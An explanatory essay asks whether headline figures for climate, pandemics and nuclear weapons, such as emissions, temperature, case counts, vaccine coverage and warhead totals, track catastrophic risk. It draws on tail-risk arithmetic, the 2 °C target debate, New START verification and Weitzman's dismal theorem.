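# Whether climate, pandemic and nuclear headline metrics track catastrophic risk

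## What the headline figures count and what catastrophic risk means

Governments and the public usually follow most large-scale risks through a few regularly published numbers, called headline metrics. For climate change, these are annual greenhouse gas emissions and the rise in global temperature. For pandemics, they are reported cases and the share of people vaccinated, and for nuclear danger, the number of warheads in the world. Agencies compile headline metrics mainly to monitor policy and compare countries. Whether these metrics also track the chance of a catastrophe, an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, is a separate question. The answer matters for how governments rank these dangers. It also matters for the claim that AI safety is unusual in having no measure of success, because people who make that claim take for granted that the older fields have good ones.

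### The current figures and their compilers

Figures for carbon dioxide emissions usually come from the annual budget of the Global Carbon Project, an international research consortium. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement in 2026, 0.4% less than the year before. When deforestation and other changes in land use are included, the projected total rises to 43.3 billion tonnes, from 42.8 billion. Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* that the fossil estimate is based on energy and cement production data. The land-use estimate comes from bookkeeping models, which track the carbon that soils and vegetation gain or lose as people clear, farm and replant land.

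These methods differ greatly in precision. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives an error margin of 8% for fossil emissions and 70% for land-use emissions. The projected fall for 2026 is small by comparison. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a plausible range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. It also reports that the latest budget raised past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide. That revision is about twice the size of the projected fall. It leaves the long-run trend largely intact because it shifts the whole series, but it is a reason not to read much into a single year.

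A broader figure covers all the main greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect over a century. Forster and colleagues put it at 56.8 billion tonnes for 2024. Governments' own inventories add up to only 45.7 billion tonnes for 2023, compared with 56.3 billion on the scientists' accounting. Most of the gap arises because governments subtract the carbon that managed forests absorb as they grow faster in carbon-rich air, whereas the scientists treat that uptake as natural.

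The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reported in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) that January to September 2026 was about 1.47 °C warmer than the average for 1850–1900, the usual stand-in for the pre-industrial climate. Its *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) gives 1.43 °C for 2025, with a margin of 0.13 °C either way. WMO (2026) explained its method in January. It calculates how far each of eight temperature datasets, most of them built from readings at weather stations and on ships and buoys, is above its own 1981–2010 average, adds 0.69 °C for the warming before that period, and averages the results. The added 0.69 °C has an uncertainty of 0.12 °C, so nearly all of the margin comes from poor knowledge of nineteenth-century temperatures rather than disagreement about present ones.

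Temperatures in single months and years also swing with El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that is now unusually strong. Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitoring service, put October 2026 at 1.75 °C and the chance that the whole year will exceed 1.5 °C at more than 99%, according to Pan Yinru's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*. Forster and colleagues, who try to remove such swings, estimate that human activity alone had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025, while the observed average for 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C. Defensible figures for "global warming" in late 2026 can therefore differ by about half a degree, depending on the period and on whether they include natural variation.

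Pandemic figures depend even more on how people collect them. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* (2026) reports more than 779 million confirmed cases and more than seven million deaths by 28 June 2026. WHO's *COVID-19 Cases* defines a confirmed case as someone who tests positive for the virus's genetic material, or who has a positive antigen test and matching symptoms or exposure. An infection is therefore counted only if somebody tests for it and a health ministry reports the result.

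Many health ministries have stopped reporting COVID-19 cases. WHO (2026) received reports of 34,248 new cases from just 55 countries in the four weeks to 26 July 2026, almost double the number in the previous four weeks, and warns that such counts do not accurately represent infection rates. Yet WHO described the virus's activity in the last of those weeks as generally low and stable worldwide. It relied on a network of sites that test samples systematically, where 3.4% of some 54,000 samples were positive.

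Vaccine coverage usually means the share of infants who have had three doses of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) gives 85% for 2025, with 90% of infants receiving at least one dose. Measles coverage was 84% for the first dose and 77% for the second. UNICEF and the WHO based the 2025 estimates on data reported by 185 countries, and they revise the whole series every year. Household surveys can be used to check official reports, but countries submitted only 18 in the latest round, compared with an average of 33 a year between 2015 and 2019.

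The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimated a total inventory of 12,187 nuclear warheads across nine states in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. These figures are estimates partly because some states withhold information. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, Britain decided in 2021 to stop publicising the size of its arsenal, and President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would do the same.

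### Risk, catastrophe and the tail

None of these numbers is a risk as analysts use the word. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), requested by the US Congress, treats risk as the answer to four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. On this understanding, catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, together with how bad that event would be. A policy therefore reduces catastrophic risk if it halves either the chance of nuclear war or the number of people who would die in one, and leaves the other unchanged.

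Tail risk, a related idea, is the part of a hazard's total risk that comes from unlikely but extreme outcomes. If an analyst lists every outcome the hazard could produce in a given year, from mildest to worst, and assigns each a probability, most of the probability usually falls near the mild end. The tail is the other end, where the worst outcomes are.

A simple calculation shows how an average can hide the tail. In World A, some hazard kills 2 million people every year without fail. In World B, the hazard kills 1 million people in an ordinary year, but each year also brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills a billion more. Average annual deaths are the same:

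World A: 2 million

World B: 1 million + (0.001 × 1,000 million) = 2 million

Over any 50 years, World B has about a 95% chance of escaping the great event (0.999 to the 50th power). If it does, its death toll is half that of World A in every year, and an official comparing their published statistics would conclude that World B was safer.

Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose World B adopts a technology that cuts ordinary deaths to 500,000 a year but doubles the yearly chance of the great event to two in a thousand. The widely watched death toll falls by half, while the true average rises to 2.5 million. The average also doesn't capture everything people might care about, since the sudden loss of a billion people could cause the food supply and governments that the survivors depend on to collapse.

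### Outcome metrics, proxies and validity

An outcome metric counts the harm itself, such as deaths. A proxy is something people measure instead because they believe it is correlated with the harm. Emissions, temperature, vaccine coverage and warheads are all proxies for catastrophe. Reported cases are both, since they count illness that has already happened but also serve as a proxy for untested infections and future deaths.

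For rare catastrophes, a proxy can be better than an outcome metric, even though outcome metrics are often better for ordinary harm. In World B, the death count is perfectly accurate but doesn't reflect the main danger until it is too late. Early warning therefore requires a proxy, and the quality of that proxy depends on the steps between it and the catastrophe.

| Headline metric | What it counts directly | What would still have to happen for a catastrophe |
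|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions | Greenhouse gases released in one year | The gases build up, the planet warms, and the warming does damage on a vast scale |
| Global temperature | Average surface warming since 1850–1900 | Heat cripples food supplies or societies, or sets off large and lasting shifts in the climate system |
| Reported cases | Positive tests that health ministries pass on | The disease escapes control and kills a large share of the people it infects |
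| Vaccine coverage | Infants vaccinated against known diseases | One of those diseases, or a new one, spreads and kills worldwide |
| Total warheads | Intact nuclear weapons, including retired ones | A state launches, by choice or by mistake, and the war grows |

Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A measure can have high validity for one purpose and almost none for another, so it makes little sense to call a headline metric good or bad without specifying the purpose. Three tests help assess a metric's validity for catastrophic risk.

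The causal test is whether a sound model, not just a plausible story, links the figure to the catastrophe. The model should show roughly how much the risk changes when the figure doubles or halves, and what else could change the risk while the figure stays the same. The timing test is whether the figure changes early enough before the harm for somebody to act. The track-record test is whether anyone has checked if places or periods with a worse figure went on to suffer more.

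Measles vaccination coverage is a strong candidate for a figure that tracks outbreak risk. The link between the two is well understood. The virus is so contagious that, according to UNICEF, 95% of children need protection to prevent outbreaks. Coverage can fall before an outbreak starts, which leaves time for a catch-up campaign. Outbreaks are also common enough to check the figure against, with 57 countries reporting large or disruptive ones in 2025. However, this evidence does not support using measles coverage as a guide to the risk from a virus that no existing vaccine covers.

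The track-record test is the hardest of the three to apply to catastrophes because there are so few events to check against. The National Academies committee, for example, found little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and noted that expert judgement is often all that analysts have for some of the risks.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Elementary probability shows that this record is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

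Suppose that the chance of the event is the same in every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By statistical convention, the record excludes a value of *p* if a run of luck this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one that solves

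(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the annual probability after *n* years without an event.

For nuclear use in war, *n* is 81, and 3/81 is roughly 3.7%. The clean record since 1945 therefore excludes only rates above about 3.7% a year. That figure is a ceiling and not an estimate of the danger, and the rates beneath it have very different implications:

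| Annual chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1%, there would still be a nearly even chance of the record observed so far. That record would be only about twice as likely if the annual chance were 0.1%, although the outlook for the coming century would be far better. Distinguishing between these cases requires other evidence, such as near misses or a model of how wars begin. Ruling out the one-in-a-thousand event in World B from the absence of such events alone would take about 3,000 years.

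Assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation, but arsenals, leaders and alliances change, and a crisis year is presumably many times as risky as a calm one. If the rate varies, the 3.7% ceiling applies to its average over the 81 years, and the rate in any one year, including the present one, could be well above 3.7%.

The 3/*n* bound depends on how likely a record with no events would be at a given rate. This reasoning is less informative for human extinction, because survivors can only observe a record without it, whether the annual chance was one in a million or one in fifty. Humanity's continued existence therefore does little to distinguish a low rate from a high one. The problem is much milder for nuclear use. A war with a few dozen detonations would have left billions of people to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is evidence about the rate, within the limits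 of the 3/*n* bound.

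## The case for relying on headline figures

Defenders of headline metrics argue that a single figure can stand for many harms if those harms share a cause, though they rarely claim that it captures everything about a danger. They also argue that, for a known disease, vaccine coverage directly measures outbreak risk. Supporters of arms control add that governments can verify and bargain over only what they can count.

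### Temperature as a common cause

At the 2010 UN climate talks in Cancún, governments adopted the goal of keeping global warming below 2 °C. In October 2014 David Victor, a political scientist, and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, urged them to drop it in a *Nature* commentary titled "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal". Robert Monroe's *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’*, an account from their university, sets out their objections. Surface temperature had stalled since 1998, they wrote, even though the planet was still absorbing heat, 93% of which went into the oceans. They added that a temperature goal didn't specify how governments should meet it. They also thought the goal was unattainable, and believed it therefore let politicians appear to act while neglecting to prepare for future warming.

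They proposed a set of planetary "vital signs" instead, much as a doctor checks blood pressure and heart rate as well as weight. Candidates included the heat stored in the oceans, Arctic temperatures, greenhouse gas concentrations and an index of extreme weather.

In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014), a reply on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, the ocean physicist Stefan Rahmstorf accepted that climate change brings many risks but argued that negotiators need "a single indicator that covers the multitude of risks". Temperature qualifies because greenhouse gases cause most of their damage by trapping energy that warms the surface, which melts ice and intensifies heatwaves. Temperature also reflects local harms, since local temperatures rise roughly in proportion to the global average over periods of about 30 years. The main exception he gave was ocean acidification, which carbon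 dioxide causes directly.

Rahmstorf and Victor disagreed about where in this chain to set the target. Rahmstorf opposed a limit on gas concentrations because climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, was uncertain. The accepted range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so the same concentration could lead to very different amounts of harm. With a temperature limit, governments could keep the goal and adjust the permitted emissions as knowledge improved. Victor drew the opposite conclusion in a long reply in The New York Times (2014). He wanted goals close to what firms and governments control, with indicators that respond to their actions within a few years. He also pointed out that central banks and trade negotiators don't rely on a single number.

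Rahmstorf's objection to the ocean alternative was more technical. In Stefan Rahmstorf's *Ocean heat storage* (2014), he noted that the oceans had absorbed about 2.5 × 10²³ joules since 1970. They have a mass of about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, and it takes about 4,000 joules to warm a kilogram of seawater by one degree. If the heat had spread evenly, the water would have warmed by

2.5 × 10²³ ÷ (1.4 × 10²¹ × 4,000) ≈ 0.045 °C

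Ocean heat does harm because it is concentrated near the surface, where temperature readings capture it better than a total in joules. The same heat spread evenly through the ocean would have had almost no effect on anyone. Total ocean heat would also keep rising for at least a thousand years after emissions reached zero, which makes it a poor test of any government's policy.

Other scientists mostly agreed with Rahmstorf, with reservations. Hare, Schleußner and Schaeffer, of the research group Climate Analytics, called the temperature limit "a very good composite indicator" of many serious risks in *UN climate change talks*. They added that separate limits on sea level or acidification would require deeper emission cuts. Pidcock (2014), in *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming*, quoted the climate scientist Nigel Arnell, who accepted that any single metric misses things.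 Arnell was happy to use vital signs to monitor the climate, but thought them too complicated for setting policy.

Reto Knutti, another of the scientists Pidcock quoted, later worked with Rogelj and others to compare the candidates more systematically in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*. They wrote that a target needs a clear relation to what it is meant to achieve, accurate measurements now and in the past, a solid understanding of how people affect it, and a simple message. They concluded that temperature meets most of these requirements, and that it can be translated into emissions because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted.

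Events since 2014 have supported each side on different points. The apparent stall in temperature was a short-term fluctuation, as Rahmstorf argued. According to the WMO, the 12 years from 2015 to 2026 are set to be the 12 warmest on record.

Victor and Kennel were more accurate about politics. The UN Environment Programme now expects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and climate pledges would lower that only to 2.6 °C, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Rahmstorf had cited an estimate that staying below 2 °C would slow annual economic growth by only 0.06 percentage points. Victor objected that this assumed almost immediate cooperation by every country and the best use of every technology, neither of which happened. But Rahmstorf had acknowledged that pessimism about politics might be justified, and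 claimed only that no physical or economic barrier made the limit impossible.

Victor and Kennel's critics had the better argument about what to limit, but Victor and Kennel were more convincing about the need to monitor more than temperature. WMO's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) introduced a new key indicator, the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the difference between the energy reaching the planet and the energy leaving it. Surface temperature was lower in 2025 than in 2024, partly because of La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, but ocean heat reached a record for the ninth year running. An observer who followed only temperature might have thought that warming had paused again.

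### Vaccine coverage and the herd immunity threshold

The path from vaccination to outbreaks is much shorter than the path from emissions to climate damage, and a few lines of algebra describe it. Let R0, the basic reproduction number, be the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random, the same share of those infections fails to happen. Each case then leads to

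R = R0 × (1 − *p*)

new cases on average. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Setting R equal to 1 and solving for *p* gives the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune to stop sustained spread:

*p* = 1 − 1/R0

For measles, with an R0 of 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. Coverage has to be higher because the vaccine doesn't work for everyone. If two doses protect 97% of recipients, the required coverage is 93.3% ÷ 0.97, or about 96%. The usual target of 95% is close to what the formula implies.

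The formula also shows how quickly the danger grows as immunity falls. The last column of this table gives the number of new cases three rounds of infection after ten infected travellers arrive in a large population (10 × R³).

| Share of people immune | New infections per case (R) | New cases in the third round |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 34 |
| 85% | 2.25 | 114 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 270 |

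Few headline metrics come with a model this explicit. The many measles outbreaks of 2025 are consistent with this model, since second-dose coverage worldwide was far below the threshold. The comparison is rough, because infant coverage doesn't measure immunity across all ages, and many older people are immune from past infection.

A bigger problem is the assumption that people mix at random. Families who refuse or cannot get vaccines often live near each other and send their children to the same schools. In 2025 a measles outbreak centred on Gaines County in west Texas grew to more than 750 cases. About 94% of kindergarten pupils across Texas had been vaccinated, but only about 82% of those in Gaines County.

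A simple example shows how an average can hide such a cluster. Imagine a country where 90% of people live in places with 97% immunity, and the other 10% belong to a community with 77% immunity. The national average is 95%:

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

Under random mixing, R would be 0.75 and an outbreak would soon fade. If members of the less vaccinated community mix mainly with each other, R there is 15 × 0.23, or about 3.5, and measles spreads fast. Elsewhere R is 15 × 0.03, or 0.45.

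This is a good reason to distrust national averages but a weak one to distrust vaccine coverage itself. The same formula correctly shows the risk when applied to the community, even though it gives false reassurance when applied to the whole country. Health officials can fix the problem by publishing coverage for each district or school, if the local records are accurate.

### Counting and verifying nuclear weapons

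The argument for counting warheads is that governments can agree to limit certain weapons and check that each side complies, whereas they can't inspect a rival's intentions. This argument doesn't require a formula linking the number of warheads to the chance of war. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian nuclear forces, shows how much counting can achieve, and also how much the count depends on convention.

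The treaty took effect in 2011 and covered strategic (long-range) weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed.

Under the treaty, each missile counted as the number of warheads actually mounted on it. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the procedure. The two countries exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. In a Type One inspection, visiting inspectors picked a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect design secrets, but inspectors still had to be able to tell how many there were.

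Even a few spot checks of this kind can deter cheating. The treaty allowed ten Type One inspections a year. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors had picked ten at random, they would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation.

Each deployed heavy bomber, by contrast, counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. A US B-52 can carry as many as 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 of them would have added 50 to the official total while being able to deliver 1,000 weapons. The official total was a product of negotiation as well as measurement, but the rule had practical advantages. Bombers normally have no nuclear weapons aboard, so inspectors would have had nothing to count. They are also slow and can turn back, which makes them less suited than missiles to a surprise attack.

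The count also left out much of the two arsenals. Together the limits allowed 3,100 warheads, about 30% of the roughly 10,500 that SIPRI estimates the two countries hold. The treaty did not cover shorter-range weapons, warheads in storage or the arsenals of other states.

Within those bounds, the system produced a great deal of information. European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty* reports that each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and that they exchanged a full set of data every six months and about 2,000 notifications a year. US officials say both countries had met the limits by 2018, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says such agreements, at their best, provide predictability, which helps rivals avoid dangerous and expensive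 build-ups.

The system broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in verification but said it would still respect the limits, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires*. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never gave a formal answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

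New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Trump called for a new and better treaty to replace it.

The public has lost information too. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the chapter behind SIPRI's totals, explain that treaty declarations used to provide official data on US and Russian strategic deployments, and that researchers must now rely on estimates. Their figure for deployed warheads worldwide rose by about 100 in a year, to 4,012, but part of the rise came from a reassessment of Russian forces. Without declarations or inspections, it is harder to tell a real build-up from a corrected estimate.

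### Direction and size

Defenders of headline metrics concede that a common cause can be a good guide to the direction of a risk but a poor guide to the size of its tail. Knutti and colleagues, who regard temperature as the best quantity for a climate target, also write that no scientific assessment has clearly justified 2 °C as safe. They compare choosing a limit to agreeing on one speed limit for all roads. The danger grows with warming, but not in proportion to it. The number of very hot days rises about sixfold with 1 °C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2 °C.

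Scientists can at least estimate that increase. They know much less about abrupt changes in the climate system. Knutti and colleagues judge that the consequences of crossing a threshold are better understood than its location. Rahmstorf gave an example while defending the 2 °C limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in its fourth assessment that the risk of irreversibly losing the Greenland ice sheet starts at 1.9 °C of warming. Its next assessment lowered that figure to 1 °C. The estimated danger at a given temperature had therefore changed greatly between the two assessments.

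## The case that headline figures miss the worst outcomes

Critics of headline metrics argue that an accurate figure can still leave out whatever determines the worst outcomes. This may happen in at least three ways.

A headline figure may measure the size of a danger without showing how likely it is. The number of warheads, for example, stays the same when a government adopts launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. A figure may also track an average and miss a threshold, as global temperature can rise smoothly past the point at which an ice sheet starts to retreat irreversibly. Or it may cover only familiar causes, as with measles vaccination, where 95% coverage gives no protection against an engineered virus.

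Extra indicators could narrow some of these gaps. But the economist Martin Weitzman argued more generally that even when analysts watch the right quantity, they may have too few observations to know how extreme it could become.

### The dismal theorem

The argument depends on the difference between thin and fat tails. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks at least exponentially as they get more extreme, while in a fat-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity, both with the same median and the same chance of exceeding 4.5 °C.

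| Chance of exceeding | Normal distribution | Fat-tailed (Pareto) distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 2% | 6% |
| 10 °C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12 °C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

The two probabilities of warming above 10 °C differ by a factor of 20,000. Yet a sample of 50 outcomes from the fat-tailed distribution would have about an even chance of containing none above 10 °C (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.49). Weitzman called his curve-fitting little better than speculation and used it only to show how much depends on the choice of distribution, which the data barely constrain.

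Two years earlier, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) had argued that limited data push analysts towards fat-tailed distributions. His central result, which he named the dismal theorem, starts from uncertainty about spread. Suppose that an outcome follows a normal distribution, but analysts must estimate its standard deviation from a few observations. They can't rule out a spread much wider than their best estimate, so they have to average over all plausible standard deviations.

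Averaging over possible spreads fattens the distribution's tail, which makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 °C or 3 °C. The chance of landing at least 6 °C above the centre is one in a billion in the first case and 2.3% in the second, so the average is about 1.1%. Almost all of that comes from the wider spread. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C would give only 0.13%. Averaging over every possible spread in the way Weitzman specified turns the normal distribution into a fat-tailed one called Student's t.

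The next ingredient is risk aversion. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have less. In the standard formula its value is

C^(−η)

where C is consumption as a multiple of today's level and η (eta) measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows without limit.

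Weitzman combined the two by letting Y be the logarithm of future consumption after climate damage, so that C = e^Y. In the bad tail, where Y is very negative, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, as e^(η|Y|). With a known spread, the normal distribution's probabilities fall even faster than that, and the expected value is finite. With an estimated spread they fall only as a power of |Y|, roughly

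|Y|^(−(*n* + *k*))

where *n* is the number of observations and *k* stands for the strength of prior knowledge. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, however large *n* is, and so is the expected benefit of protecting that consumption. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

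More observations only push the problem further into the tail. With 50 observations, an η of 2 and an observed spread of 1 in Y, the product of value and probability starts to rise again only once consumption falls below a billionth of today's level. People would have died long before consumption fell that far, so the infinity itself comes from outcomes that have no real meaning.

Weitzman knew this and imposed a floor on consumption. He tied it to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. A common estimate is about 100 times annual consumption per person, which puts the floor at 1% of today's level. He thought the survival of civilisation might be worth much more, and at 1,000 times annual consumption the floor drops to 0.1%.

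A bound removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman calculated that, with the higher value and an η of 2, society should be willing to pay 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With the lower value, the same formula gives 33%.

### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that under the standard formula, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

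He also doubted that temperature could rise without limit. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he inferred that climate sensitivity cannot be much above 12 °C. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that even if physics caps the temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme heat would do. Nordhaus's own model, extended to 10 °C, implies a 19% loss of output, although Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant it for such temperatures. With that loss, the world would still be 44 times as rich as today after two centuries of 2% annual growth, instead of 55 times. A simple formula that the economist Robert Pindyck used in the same debate gives a 91% loss at 10 °C.

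Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated how quickly such falls become rarer as they get larger, and expressed this as an exponent, which is lower when the tail is fatter. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected value becomes infinite only if η exceeds one plus this exponent. The exponent across all the disasters was about 4.2, so η would have to exceed about 5.2, well above the usual estimates.

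This evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, which lowers the required η to 3.4, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck attributes to the economic literature. These were also national collapses, when other countries could still trade and send aid, so they offer little guidance on a collapse that affects every country at once.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the distribution of warming might have a fat tail but denied that this settles policy. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution, each with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5 °C. He then assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some temperature, because the catastrophe is already as bad as it can get.

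If that happens at 15 °C, the expected value of an extra unit under his formulas is about 17 times its present value with the fat tail and 13 times with the thin one. If it happens at 5 °C, the figures are about 8 for the fat tail and 10 for the thin one. The thin tail gives the higher value in this case because it assigns more probability to warming of 2 to 4 °C. The case for cutting emissions can therefore be stronger without a fat tail, depending on the temperature at which damage becomes catastrophic.

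Pindyck argued that a society facing several catastrophic threats would have to pay less to avoid each one than it would if that threat were the only one. Suppose a society would pay 10% of its income to avoid a climate catastrophe, and that it faces 12 such threats, including pandemics and nuclear terrorism. It can't spend 120% of its income to avoid them all.

Both critics still took extreme outcomes seriously. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a clear case where the theorem applied, but that the possibility needed constant attention. Pindyck wrote that extreme outcomes are central to climate policy. Other work suggests that such outcomes can matter a great deal without producing an infinite value. Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that its welfare estimates depended strongly on tail risks, although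 the weight given to future generations could also matter.

Even if the objections to infinite losses are right, a good record on the average cannot by itself put a limit on the probability of extreme outcomes, because thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions can produce nearly the same record. A limit has to come from other knowledge, such as a physical law or a well-tested model. Weitzman thought asteroids were less worrying than climate change because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth.

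However, the argument doesn't show that the tail is large, because a record that fits both distributions is no better evidence for the fat-tailed one. Weitzman guessed that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10 °C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20 °C, though he called these numbers extremely crude. He started from the average upper limit in 22 studies and raised it to allow for carbon escaping from warming soils and similar effects. Nordhaus pointed out that averaging upper limits exaggerates the tail unless all the studies use the same data, since combining independent evidence should narrow the range.

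### The dispute over research on worst cases

If headline metrics can't put bounds on the worst outcomes, researchers have to study those outcomes directly. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that climate scientists had largely failed to do so. It proposed a research programme on how warming could cause a global catastrophe, defined as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

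Part of their evidence came from text-mining studies by Florian Jehn and co-authors, which measured how often climate research and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) discuss different levels of warming. Warming of 3 °C or above received less coverage in IPCC reports than its likelihood warranted, and the reports had shifted their focus over time towards 2 °C and below. Kemp was a co-author of one of these studies. *Climate Endgame* adds that none of the IPCC's 14 special reports had dealt with catastrophic climate change.

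Kemp and colleagues suggested several reasons for the neglect. The Paris Agreement made 1.5 °C and 2 °C the natural levels to study. Scientists don't want to seem alarmist, and the IPCC works by consensus. Chains of failure, such as a crop loss that leads to export bans and then conflict, are much harder to model than a single hazard.

Danger can grow quickly with temperature. For example, the chance that the four largest maize-producing regions lose more than 10% of their output in a given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Warming could also leave societies less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. That danger would stay hidden until the other disaster happened.

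Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie published a reply in October 2022, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that catastrophic scenarios deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them. They found that about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts referred to the highest-emission scenarios, which most experts now consider implausible. They also argued that Kemp and colleagues had used an implausible scenario, which assumes heavy reliance on coal and no climate policy in 2100.

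Burgess and colleagues preferred a scenario that leads to 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. They cited estimates that this would reduce global output by 2 to 15%, though income per person would still more than double in most countries. They also warned that exaggeration harms people. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

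Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting high-emission scenarios is a poor proxy for research on catastrophe. This argument is persuasive, though limited. Researchers can use an extreme scenario to project wheat yields without examining whether famine would bring down governments. The text-mining studies have a similar weakness, since a report can mention 4 °C often without covering mass death. Scientists could easily overuse implausible emissions scenarios while neglecting how societies might collapse.

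Later projections support Burgess and colleagues on emissions. The UN Environment Programme's current estimate of 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 is in the middle of their range. It is also close to the 3 °C that Kemp and colleagues use as their marker for extreme climate change, so warming could pass that level even if the estimate is only slightly too low.

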